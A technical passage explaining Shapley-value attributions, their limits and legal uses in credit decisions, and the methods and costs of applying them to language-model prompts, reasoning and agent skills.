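$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees a similar output} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The user decides how close two outputs must be to count as similar. In the example, the guarantor now gets 1 and debt gets 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that with this value function a feature gets zero if and only if it is irrelevant.

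The repair loses useful information. The attributions add up to 1 instead of to a number of percentage points, and none can be negative, so they no longer show whether a feature raised or lowered the risk. They can also be harder to compute, because computing them is NP-hard even for the logical circuits whose ordinary Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time.

A milder version sets $v(S)$ to the probability that the output stays similar when the features in $S$ are fixed. Létoffé and colleagues tested it on all 112 possible inputs to six small decision trees. The SHAP library gave an irrelevant feature a larger score than a relevant one in 43 cases, and their modified version did so in none. The trees came from earlier work on SHAP's failures, so we can't use 43 out of 112 to estimate how often the problem occurs elsewhere. The milder version also isn't guaranteed to avoid the problem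 in general.

Marques-Silva and colleagues make the full repair practical for larger models by using only a sample of rows to check whether a set of features is sufficient. They compared the resulting rankings with SHAP's on ten tables and a set of handwritten digits, and found essentially no correlation among the top features. They regard this as further evidence against SHAP, but it shows only that the two scores measure different things. Using a sample also brings back a weakness of the conditional definition. If no other row in the sample has the applicant's exact income, income alone counts as sufficient, unless the analyst treats similar incomes as equal.

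### How people use the values

The evidence on whether these explanations help people is mixed. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's experiment with 122 participants suggested that explanations improved people's understanding of a model. A 2019 study by Weerts and colleagues, cited by Kumar and colleagues, found no evidence that SHAP helped users judge whether a prediction was correct.

The two results are compatible. The attributions describe how a model reached its output and contain no information about the true outcome. A user can notice a mistake only if they have information the model lacks, such as that a large debt on the applicant's record has already been repaid.

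Explanations can also make mistakes harder to notice. In a 2018 experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants who saw a transparent model with only a few features were better at predicting its output, but no better at following its advice when that would have helped them. They were also worse at detecting and correcting its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The experiment tested readable models rather than SHAP, so it is also a warning for people who follow Rudin's advice.

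Professionals misread the values too. Kaur and colleagues observed and surveyed data scientists who used tools such as the SHAP library, and found that many misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use. Passi and Jackson studied a company's data science team and saw managers declare a model useful because its most important features matched their intuition. When other features did not match, a data scientist told them that models use complicated mathematics and can find things people do not know. People who accept a model whether or not its important features match their intuition cannot use those features to detect a bad model.

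### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Lenders have a legal reason to care about these limits. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the principal reasons, and they must be specific. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Lenders usually list no more than four reasons, such as card balances that are too high compared with the cards' credit limits.

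Shapley values fit this duty fairly well. The lender can describe each of the features that raised the applicant's risk the most in a sentence. But the choice of baseline can change their order. The applicant in the linear credit model earns $30,000 and owes $40,000. With the average applicant as the baseline, debt contributes 10 points and income 8, so debt comes first. Suppose the baseline is instead the average approved applicant, who earns $65,000 and owes $15,000. Then debt contributes 12.5 points and income 14, so income comes first. The second comparison is closer to what a rejected applicant wants to know, which is why other people got the loan.

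A lender that relies on Shapley values can also give the wrong reason for a refusal. If the bank refuses everyone with a risk above 35%, it will reject the applicant with a guarantor and high debt. Only debt has a positive attribution, but paying it off would not have changed the decision. The lender should therefore change each listed feature and rerun the model before sending the notice. If no single change reverses the decision, the lender can try changing several features together, since a refusal may have more than one cause.

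### The European right to an explanation

European law requires more than a list of reasons. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The case arose after a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

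According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the judgment requires the company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm or describing every step of the calculation is not enough. The explanation must be easy to understand and enable the person to challenge the decision. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

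The Court also suggested telling people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, such as the earlier advice to pay off $16,000 of debt or earn $20,000 more. Shapley values do not provide such targets, so the bank would have to add them.

A list of Shapley values alone would therefore probably not satisfy the judgment. It shows which data mattered but leaves out the bank's limit and how the bank turns a score into a decision, and few applicants would understand the numbers. The list could be a useful part of an adequate explanation if it came with recorded values, a plain description of the procedure and one or two tested counterfactuals.

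The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive adds a separate right from 20 November 2026. According to SmarterArticles, the GDPR right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas the directive applies whenever automated processing is involved in assessing a borrower. Borrowers can request a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also ask for a person to review the decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that the directive's language is similar to the GDPR's, which makes the GDPR an important guide to what the explanation must contain. Shapley values could help explain the effect on the decision, but not the risks of automated processing.

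Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including systems that evaluate creditworthiness. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the organisation that uses such a system must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision to a person significantly affected by it. Shapley values can help identify those elements, but they cannot show whether a loan officer reviewed the score or simply accepted it.

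Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. Many rejected borrowers will already have that right under the GDPR or the credit directive, so Article 86 may matter little for consumer loans and could be more important for other decisions, such as hiring.

Legal researchers are still working out how to match these duties with technical methods. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) translates the Act's requirements into three properties that researchers can assess: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. It ranks explanation methods by how well they fit those requirements. The ranking can help a company choose a method, but a legal explanation may also need to cover matters outside the model's calculation.

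The ability to challenge a decision is particularly hard to provide. Alice Huang (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, defines it as having enough information to demand that the decision be revoked, which differs from knowing how to get a better result next time. Suppose the linear model's applicant owes $4,000, but a clerk typed $40,000. Her correct risk is 20%, and she should have received the loan. The Shapley values for the incorrect data still add up, and advice to pay off $16,000 still describes the model correctly. She can discover the mistake only if the notice includes the debt the bank has on record.

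Huang proposes letting people choose a limited number of changes and test them on the model. The applicant could enter her real debt and see the predicted risk fall from 38% to 20%, which would give her a specific reason to demand a new decision. For a classical model, the bank would need to run only one prediction per test.

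## Why the Shapley calculation is hard to set up for a language model

The calculations so far used a row of named columns, a rule for filling in absent values, and a model that returns one number. A prompt has no columns, and a missing word has no average value to fill in. Before applying the Shapley formula to a language model, an analyst therefore has to choose which parts of the prompt to treat as features, how to handle missing ones, and how to get one number from text that can differ from one run to the next. Each choice can change the attributions.

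### Choosing the features

A token's meaning depends on its neighbours, unlike a debt column, which means the same thing for every applicant. Many tokens are also only fragments of words. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, report that GPT-2, an early language model, produces 8.1 times as many tokens per character for Hindi as for English. They argue that splitting a word into many pieces dilutes its attribution.

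Words are easier to read than tokens, but they interact strongly. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the film review "Her acting never fails to impress". Hiding "never" turns the predicted sentiment from positive to negative. To see how grouping affects the attributions, suppose that "Her acting" is always present and that a model gives these invented probabilities of a positive review:

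| Text present after "Her acting" | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| never | 40% |
| fails | 10% |
| to impress | 90% |
| never fails | 80% |
| never to impress | 24% |
| fails to impress | 4% |
| never fails to impress | 96% |

With three features, "never" gets 28 points, "to impress" gets 15 and "fails" gets 3. If "never fails" is a single feature, there are only two orders of arrival, and the attributions are

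$$\phi_{\text{never fails}} = \tfrac12(80-50) + \tfrac12(96-90) = 18, \qquad \phi_{\text{to impress}} = \tfrac12(90-50) + \tfrac12(96-80) = 28$$

Both versions add up to 46 points, but they have different most important features. In the first version, "never" gets credit for raising "fails to impress" from 4% to 96%. The second version keeps "never" and "fails" together, so it doesn't include that comparison.

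Both divisions are correct for their own features, so the choice should depend on what the reader wants to compare. Kang and colleagues use words for film reviews and sentences for questions about Wikipedia articles. *MaxShapley* (2025) divides credit among the source documents behind a search system's answer. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) divides a prompt into four fields, which gives only 16 coalitions, and computes exact Banzhaf values, which are related to Shapley values but weight all coalitions equally. Larger features need fewer coalitions, but an attribution for a whole document does not show which sentence mattered.

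### Removing text from a prompt

Researchers have several ways to make part of a text absent. The table applies four of them to the word "fails" and names the closest definition of absence for tabular data:

| Method | Possible result | Closest tabular definition |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the word | Her acting never to impress | None |
| Insert a mask token | Her acting never (mask) to impress | Fixed baseline |
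| Insert a neutral filler | Her acting never happens to impress | Fixed baseline |
| Let another model fill the gap | Her acting never ceases to impress | Conditional |

Deletion often breaks the grammar. It also moves every later token to an earlier position, and Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) point out in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* that a token's internal representation often depends on its position. The output can therefore change even if the deleted word carried no useful information. Sometimes deletion leaves a fluent sentence with a different meaning. Without "never", the review becomes "Her acting fails to impress", which is a clear negative statement rather than a positive one with a word missing.

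A mask token keeps the length the same, and some models are trained to handle it. BERT, for example, was trained to predict words hidden behind a mask. Most generative models are trained to predict the next token of ordinary text, which contains no masks, so they don't learn to treat a mask as missing information. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) describes a special token for unknown words as better suited to classifiers trained with masks. The method has drawbacks even for those classifiers. *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty* (2024) tested BERT and other models and found that special tokens, particularly the mask, typically did more damage than other ways of altering the text.

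Neutral filler works best when someone can write a natural replacement. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) explains how FinBERT, a classifier for financial text, scores a sentence about "strong earnings for this quarter". The baseline sentence has "financial statement for this year" instead. The sentiment score rises from about −0.04 for the baseline to 0.94 for the original, and the attributions are 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter". This explanation is sensible, but a person had to choose the baseline, and many words have no neutral substitute. In the film review, "happens" is bland on its own, but "never happens to impress" is a criticism.

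Text from another model can fill the gap naturally, but it may restore the information that the analyst wanted to remove. If the model replaces "fails" with "ceases" in "never fails to impress", the meaning stays the same, so "fails" would appear to contribute nothing. The conditional definition has the same effect on tables when one column reveals another. Generating text also takes time. *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (2023) reports that using BERT to fill the gaps made one explanation method ten times slower without significantly improving the explanations.

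Basu and Chakraborty measured how much the choice matters when testing an explanation. They kept the 20% of tokens the explanation ranked highest, removed the rest, and checked how much of the original prediction remained. They repeated this with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of random selections that preserved the prediction less well than the explanation's top tokens did, so a useless explanation scores about 50%.

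Attention weights determine how the network combines information from different tokens. On short film reviews, explanations of GPT-2 based on these weights had a win rate of 59.8% when tokens were deleted, but 12.9% and 13.4% when they were replaced with two kinds of special token. The main experiment therefore compared deleting tokens with replacing them by tokens from other texts, which resembles the interventional definition. For a Llama model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement, so the same explanation looked either very good or worse than random.

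That was the largest gap. Across 28 combinations of models and tasks, changing the method moved five combinations across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence, though the median gap on short texts was only 1.7 points. *SyntaxShap* (2024) also found little difference for Mistral 7B between blocking attention to unimportant tokens and replacing them with random ones. The difference was slight for GPT-2, and the explanation methods kept the same ranking.

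Neither experiment directly measured how much Shapley values depend on the definition of absence. They may be more sensitive to it than these results suggest, because the altered prompts determine both the attributions and the test. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing explanations only when the prompts are altered in the same way.

Sridhar and colleagues propose correcting the model's outputs instead of searching for a better filler. Removing words can push a model systematically towards certain answers, a distortion called missingness bias. Their method, MCal, fits a linear correction

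$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

to the model's logits $z$, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. The fit makes the corrected predictions on altered inputs match the original predictions as closely as possible. A separate correction for each fraction of missing words works better than a single one. On medical questions with Llama 3.1, MCal often reduced the bias more than other approaches did, including retraining. But the resulting Shapley values describe the model together with its correction, and fitting one requires logits.

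### Turning an answer into a number

The Shapley formula subtracts one output from another, so the analyst must reduce each answer to a number. This is simple when the model chooses a label, because the number can be a logit, such as the one for the token "positive". But a logit has meaning only relative to the others. Suppose the only possible answers are "yes" and "no". If the logit for "yes" rises from 2 to 3 while the one for "no" rises from 1 to 4, the probability of "yes" falls from 73% to 27%. An attribution based on the "yes" logit alone would have the wrong sign, so the difference between the two logits is a safer choice.

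For longer answers, a common choice is the log-probability of the original answer. The analyst saves the answer $y$ that the full prompt produced, then measures how probable the same tokens are after each reduced prompt $x_S$:

$$v(S) = \log p(y \mid x_S) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x_S, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose a two-token answer comes from a document in the prompt. With the document, the tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.72. Without it, they have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, so the answer has a probability of 0.09. Removing the document makes the answer one eighth as probable and lowers its log-probability by about 2.08. The whole change comes from the first token, because the second is still easy to predict when the first token of the saved answer is already in the input.

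This measure takes one model call per coalition and doesn't require the model to generate new text. Kang and colleagues divide it by the number of tokens, which makes answers of different lengths easier to compare. But it measures support for one exact wording, so the score can fall even if a reduced prompt leads to the same conclusion in different words.

Limited access to token probabilities can also be a problem. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) explains that a reduced prompt can make the original output's tokens very improbable. A service that returns probabilities only for the most likely tokens would then omit the ones the calculation needs.

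The alternative is to generate a new answer for each coalition and compare it with the original. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the similarity between two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists. If $E$ is the embedding model and $y_S$ the new answer, then

$$v(S) = \frac{E(y_S) \cdot E(y)}{\lVert E(y_S) \rVert\,\lVert E(y) \rVert}$$

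Other measures match the tokens of the two answers by meaning, as BERTScore does, or use a model to estimate whether one text follows from the other. All of these need only the text of the answers. *Multi-Level Explanations* compares several of them. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses BERTScore for services such as GPT-4o mini, which it says withhold logits and token probabilities. The paper avoids embedding similarity because it tests the explanations with that measure, and an explanation fitted to the same score would have an unfair advantage.

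A similarity score can also miss an important change. "The applicant qualifies" and "The applicant does not qualify" may score as similar because they share a topic and most of their words, even though they state opposite decisions. When a correct answer exists, the analyst can grade each answer for correctness instead.

| Output | What it measures | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token logit | Preference for one label or word | Logits |
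| Log-probability of the original answer | Support for the same wording | Probabilities for every token of that answer |
| Semantic similarity | Closeness in meaning to the original answer | Text only |
| Task score | Whether the answer or action succeeds | Text or results, and a way to grade them |

### Different answers to the same prompt

Chatbots usually choose each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly this choice favours the most probable tokens. The log-probability of a saved answer avoids this randomness, but measures that require a new answer can give different values for the same coalition.

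This can break the Shapley properties, as Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, show. With two features, the attributions are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12[v(1) - v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac12[v(1,2) - v(2)], \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12[v(2) - v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac12[v(1,2) - v(1)]$$

Adding the two Shapley values should cancel $v(1)$, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. But if a program generates a new answer each time it computes $v(1)$, the first answer might score 0.6 and the second 0.4. The total is then wrong by $\tfrac12(0.6 - 0.4) = 0.1$, so efficiency fails.

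Naudot and colleagues compare four settings. The first generates a new answer each time the formula requires one, and the second stores one answer per coalition and reuses it. The third, sliding-window, calculates Shapley values within small groups of neighbouring features while keeping all other features present, then averages each feature's values over the groups that contain it. The fourth, leave-one-out, removes one feature at a time from the full prompt.

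| Setting | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer every time | No | Only if the observed values match | Only if the observed values match |
| Stored answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |

They count symmetry and the null player property as satisfied in the first setting, but a feature is sure to get zero attribution only if every answer generated with it scores the same as the corresponding answer without it. A sentence that has no effect on the model's probabilities can therefore still get a nonzero attribution by chance.

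The two shortcuts can fail even without randomness. Suppose a prompt contains three documents. The first two state the same fact, the third is irrelevant, and the answer scores 1 if either of the first two is present and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values are ½, ½ and 0. Leave-one-out gives all three documents 0, just as hiding one input at a time did for "1 OR 1". A sliding window of two documents gives the first and second ½ each in the window they share. The second gets 0 in the window it shares with the third, because the first document is always present there. The second document's average is therefore ¼ and the first's is ½, although the two are interchangeable, and the attributions add up to ¾ instead of 1.

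Storing answers restores all three properties and avoids repeated model calls, but it does not remove the randomness. If a stored answer is unusual, the attributions divide its score as if it were typical. Generating several answers per coalition and averaging their scores reduces this error, but Naudot and colleagues note that it does not restore efficiency if the program draws new samples each time. Storing the averages would reduce the error and restore efficiency. An analyst could also repeat the whole calculation and report how much the attributions vary.

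Naudot and colleagues tested the settings on GPT-4.1 mini with lists of 4 to 10 symptoms. As the number of symptoms changed, the attributions from stored answers stayed closest to those from new answers, while leave-one-out fluctuated most. They tested only one model, at a low temperature, where answers vary relatively little.

### Reasoning and tool use

Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Each token they write becomes part of the input for the next one, so a sentence in the prompt can affect the answer directly or through the reasoning. Let $r$ be the original reasoning. The analyst can keep it fixed or let it change:

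$$v_{\text{fixed}}(S) = \log p(y \mid x_S, r), \qquad v_{\text{new}}(S) = \log \sum_{r'} p(r' \mid x_S)\,p(y \mid x_S, r')$$

If the original reasoning ends with "so the answer is 42", the model will probably answer 42 even after the analyst removes the question's figures from the prompt. Those figures then get little credit, although the reasoning depended on them. The second formula includes their effect on the reasoning, but it sums over every chain of reasoning the model could write, so in practice an analyst has to sample chains for each coalition, and each chain can be long.

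Naudot and colleagues suggest treating the reasoning steps as features. This raises the same problem, because the model generated each step with the earlier ones as input. If the third step is deleted, the fourth may still contain its result. The written steps also may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

Tools add text that neither the user nor the model wrote, and removing part of the prompt can change that text. Suppose an agent, a language model that can carry out actions, searches a company's files before answering. If the analyst removes one instruction from the prompt, the agent may use different search words, open different files and take ten steps instead of four. A document that was a feature in the original run may never appear in another, so the analyst cannot simply mark it as present or absent. Using the same retrieved documents in every run makes the calculation possible,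 but the attributions then leave out each instruction's effect on the search.

### Steps and skills of an agent

One way to avoid these difficulties is to explain the agent's written instructions, such as a skill, instead of a single run. A skill is a reusable file of instructions, examples and scripts for a type of task. Its parts stay the same from run to run, and the output being explained can be the agent's success rate.

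Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillShapley*, calculated Shapley values for the steps in three skills, which had 9, 10 and 11 steps. They ran an agent at a temperature of zero with every possible selection of steps, from 512 selections for the shortest skill to 2,048 for the longest. In a factory scheduling skill, a step that told the agent when to consider moving a job to another machine had a value of 11.6 percentage points. In a document-editing skill, a sentence that only explained the cause of a formatting problem had a value of −1.9 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that useful steps connect a condition to an action.

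The exact Shapley values are based on coarse success rates, because each selection of steps was tested on only three cases and could only score 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Success fell fastest when the researchers removed the steps with the highest Shapley values, but they measured this with the same results they had used to calculate the values, so it is weak evidence about new tasks. They also warn that a step can score highly just because later steps cannot run without it, and that the method does not suit workflows whose length changes or tasks with subjective grades.

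Removing a step can also leave a broken document. For example, an instruction to run a script makes no sense if the script is absent. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Skill Worth?*, therefore allow a coalition only if it includes everything its members depend on. They add the parts in orders that respect these dependencies and, where possible, keep each section together. Their method drops the symmetry requirement, as asymmetric Shapley values for causal graphs do. The values also depend on how the program samples the valid orders. If part A must come before part B and part C can go anywhere, three orders are valid, but the program samples the one that starts with C half of the time and each of the others a quarter of the time.

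Li and colleagues also measure the effect of a prompt's length. They calculate each part's value twice, once with absent parts deleted and once with neutral padding of the same length in their place:

$$\text{context cost} = \phi_{\text{padding}} - \phi_{\text{deletion}}$$

Suppose a rule adds 5 points to the success rate when absent text is replaced with padding, but only 2 when that text is deleted instead. The rule's content then raises the rate by 5 points and its length lowers it by 3, so an editor should shorten the rule rather than remove it. This assumes that the padding affects the agent only through its length.

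The tests used a GPT-5.5 agent on mathematics, office documents, spreadsheets and simulated household tasks. The values of the parts added up to between 95% and 104% of the measured improvement from each skill's content. This confirms that the sampling worked, but it is little evidence that the individual values are right, because in permutation sampling the values from any complete order add up to the total. In more informative tests with planted parts, the method gave credit to two redundant parts, whereas leave-one-out gave both zero.

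An editing model then used the values to shorten the skills to 69% of their original length on average. On new tasks, the average score fell by 1.3 points. None of the four changes in score was statistically significant, so Li and colleagues call the compression lossless, but the samples were too small to support that claim. On the mathematics tasks, the score fell by 4.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.5 points to a gain of 4.8.

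## Computing attributions for language model prompts

Once an analyst has chosen the features, a way to remove them and a number to explain, computing exact Shapley values takes one model call for every coalition. Chen and Guo explain FinBERT's output for a sentence with three phrases, which takes eight calls. A financial report divided into five sections takes $2^5 = 32$. The same report divided into 100 sentences would take $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Methods for longer prompts therefore sample coalitions, merge features or measure something simpler.

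### From calls to computation and money

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tests several of the methods described below on Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights. The model uses each weight about once per token, for one multiplication and one addition, or roughly 64 billion operations per token. If a prompt and its saved answer total 2,000 tokens, one call takes about 128 trillion operations. A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second finishes the call in 0.32 seconds. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the call costs $0.002.

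An explanation with 20,000 calls would then take 1.8 hours and cost $40. Scoring a saved answer takes about as many operations as writing it did, so the explanation takes roughly 20,000 times as much computation as the answer. That ratio is not unusual, since KernelSHAP's default settings gave a ratio of 208,800 for a table with 20 features. The language model's explanation takes longer because each call takes 0.32 seconds, about 390,000 times as long as one of Tolay's XGBoost predictions in a large batch.

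Several methods can reduce the computation, time or money needed to calculate attributions. Deleting text shortens the prompt, so if each sentence has a 50% chance of being removed, the average call processes about half of the text. Replacing words with mask tokens saves no computation. The calls are independent, so a program can run many of them in one batch, which takes less time and uses the GPU more fully but doesn't reduce the number of operations. Some commercial services also charge less for batches that don't need immediate results.

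Models like Qwen3 process text from left to right, so two prompts that begin with the same words can share cached computation up to their first difference. If 1,500 of the 2,000 tokens are fixed instructions that come before the text being explained, each call processes only the other 500. When the program removes one of 100 equally long sentences at a time, reusing the unchanged beginning saves about half the work. Random coalitions benefit much less, because two of them agree on the first sentence only half the time and on the first two only a quarter of the time.

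These figures assume the value function scores a saved answer. If each coalition needs a new answer, the model has to generate it one token at a time, which is slower, and comparing it with the original answer adds more computation.

### Removing parts of the prompt

TokenSHAP, which Horovicz and Goldshmidt introduced in 2024, treats every token in the prompt as a feature. As Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, the program leaves out different sets of tokens, generates a new answer each time, and compares its words with those of the original answer to measure how similar the two are. A token's score is the average similarity with the token present minus the average with it absent. The program calls the model once for each sampled prompt and once for the original answer.

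How the program samples token combinations affects what it estimates. If every combination is equally likely, the score approaches the Banzhaf value, which weights all combinations equally, instead of the Shapley value.

Vitale and colleagues' method, FeatureSHAP, reduces the number of features. A splitter divides the prompt into meaningful units, a modifier deletes some of them, and a comparator scores the new answer against the original. For programming tasks described in English, the splitter is another language model, GPT-4.1 mini. For source code, it is a parser that separates the statements. A prompt of 200 tokens might become eight features, which have only 256 coalitions.

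For larger numbers of features, an analyst can evaluate only a set share of the combinations, called the sampling ratio. At a fixed ratio, the number of calls still grows exponentially with the number of features. Sampling 1% of the combinations takes about 10,000 calls for 20 features and more than ten million for 30.

Vitale and colleagues tested FeatureSHAP by inserting an irrelevant sentence, such as one about zebras navigating caves, into a programming prompt. They kept only the cases where the model's output stayed exactly the same, and in these FeatureSHAP gave the added sentence a score close to zero. The check is useful, but an unchanged output shows only that the sentence has no effect when the rest of the prompt is present. The sentence could still matter in smaller coalitions, so its true Shapley value may not be zero. The paper describes the scores in this test as exact, but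 it also gives a sampling ratio of zero, which keeps only what it calls the essential combinations. It is therefore unclear how close the scores are to exact Shapley values.

Vitale and colleagues surveyed 37 software engineers and researchers from their own academic network, who judged the explanations meaningful and said the explanations helped with decisions. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so they cannot show that an instruction pulled the output in the opposite direction from the others.

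The sliding window that Naudot and colleagues propose keeps the features small but considers only coalitions in which nearby features are missing. With $n$ features and a window of $w$, there are $n-w+1$ windows, each with $2^w$ coalitions. Neighbouring windows share half of their coalitions, so a program that stores its results needs

$$2^w + (n-w)\,2^{w-1}$$

calls. For 100 sentences and a window of five, this comes to 1,552. A literal run of the algorithm without stored results would take 15,360. The number of calls grows only in proportion to the length of the prompt, but the method can't detect an interaction between sentences that are far apart. If the first and last sentences state the same fact, each gets zero credit for it.

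With a window of one sentence, this method is leave-one-out, which takes 101 model calls for 100 sentences. AttriBoT (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) approximates these scores with less computation.

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues also introduced in 2024, removes random sets of sources and fits a linear model to the log-probability of the original answer. It uses the LASSO, a regression with a penalty on the size of the weights:

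$$\min_{w_0,\,w}\;\sum_{S}\Bigl(v(S) - w_0 - \sum_{i \in S} w_i\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, which suits answers that depend on only a few sentences. In that case, the number of calls needed should, in theory, grow in proportion to the number of important sources and only with the logarithm of the total number of sources. The analyst chooses the number of calls. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used between 2 and 8 times $n \log_2 n$ calls for the LASSO with $n$ features, which is about 1,300 to 5,300 calls for 100 features. Unlike Shapley values, the weights do not have to add up to the difference between the full prompt and an empty one.

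### Scoring by nearest neighbours

TokenShapley avoids calling the language model for each coalition. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, use a network to turn the words before each token of the context into a list of numbers, and store that list with the token that follows. To explain one token of the answer, the program looks for the stored lists closest to the one for the words before that token. The stored tokens then vote on what should come next, with closer matches counting for more. The value function is

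$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the nearest neighbours in } S \text{ vote for the answer's token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An algorithm can count the relevant coalitions for this kind of vote without listing them, in time that grows with the square of the number of context tokens. The resulting Shapley values are exact for the nearest-neighbour vote, but they do not measure what the language model would have written without part of its context.

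TokenShapley does well at finding evidence for a name, number or date. Xiao and colleagues report 11% to 23% higher accuracy than earlier methods on two collections of answers with known sources. It does much worse at predicting the effect of removing text. Trinh and colleagues measured this on HotpotQA, a set of questions about several Wikipedia articles, using a score that is close to 1 when attributions predict the relative effects of different removals. With a Llama model of 8 billion weights, TokenShapley scored 0.12 and ContextCite scored 0.87, though ContextCite has an advantage on this test because its regression fits almost the same quantity. TokenShapley may still be more useful for checking a date in an answer.

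### "Never fails" and the Fourier form

The methods above give one number to each feature, which works badly for a phrase like "never fails". Kang and colleagues designed SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, to find the combinations that matter. It writes the value function as a sum with one term for each group of features $T$:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\,F(T), \qquad F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\,v(S)$$

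This is a Fourier transform with the same terms that OddSHAP uses. The coefficient $F(T)$ measures how strongly the output depends on whether the number of group members present is even or odd.

The invented film-review probabilities from the previous section show what this reveals. Suppose that "Her acting" and "to impress" are always present, and only "never" and "fails" can be removed. The probability of a positive review is 90% with neither word, 24% with "never" alone, 4% with "fails" alone and 96% with both. The coefficients are

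| Group | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Neither word | $(90 + 24 + 4 + 96)/4$ | 53.5 |
| never | $(90 - 24 + 4 - 96)/4$ | −6.5 |
| fails | $(90 + 24 - 4 - 96)/4$ | 3.5 |
| never, fails | $(90 - 24 - 4 + 96)/4$ | 39.5 |

The first coefficient is the average output. The other terms contribute to the variation around that average in proportion to their squared coefficients, and the pair accounts for 97% of it.

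The pair nevertheless has no effect on the Shapley values, because it has an even number of members. The values are

$$\phi_i = -2 \sum_{\substack{T \ni i \\ |T| \text{ odd}}} \frac{F(T)}{|T|}$$

In the example, "never" gets $-2 \times (-6.5) = 13$ points and "fails" gets $-2 \times 3.5 = -7$. Adding "never" lowers the probability by 66 points when "fails" is absent and raises it by 92 when "fails" is present. The average of these two effects is 13, which doesn't show how much the effect of "never" depends on "fails".

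### How SPEX finds a few interactions among many

With 100 features there are $2^{100}$ possible groups, so SPEX assumes that only a small number of coefficients are large (sparsity) and that the large ones belong to small groups. Kang and colleagues report that most important interactions involve fewer than five features.

SPEX chooses its coalitions in families. Each family is built from one starting coalition and eight random sets of words. For every possible selection of these sets, SPEX switches the words in the selected sets between present and absent, which gives $2^8 = 256$ coalitions. A Fourier transform of their 256 outputs sorts all the possible interactions into 256 bins and returns the sum of the coefficients in each bin. Large coefficients are rare, so many bins contain only one of them.

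The program then works out which interaction a bin contains. It repeats the family from a different starting coalition, and a coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the words switched at the start. For example, switching only "never" reverses the sign of the term for "never" and "fails" together but doesn't change the term for "fails" alone. Testing every word separately would take as many starting coalitions as there are words, so SPEX switches many words at once, following a pattern from an error-correcting code of the kind used to send messages over noisy channels. The sequence of sign changes then identifies the words in the group, even if some measurements are inaccurate. Once the program has identified one interaction, it can account for that interaction's effect on other bins and look for more.

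Kang and colleagues use three families, each with about $5 \log_2 n$ starting coalitions, so the number of calls is roughly

$$3 \times 256 \times 5 \log_2 n$$

This gives about 25,500 calls for 100 features and 38,300 for 1,000, so ten times as many features require only about 50% more calls. Butler and colleagues give a figure of about 20,000 for 100 features.

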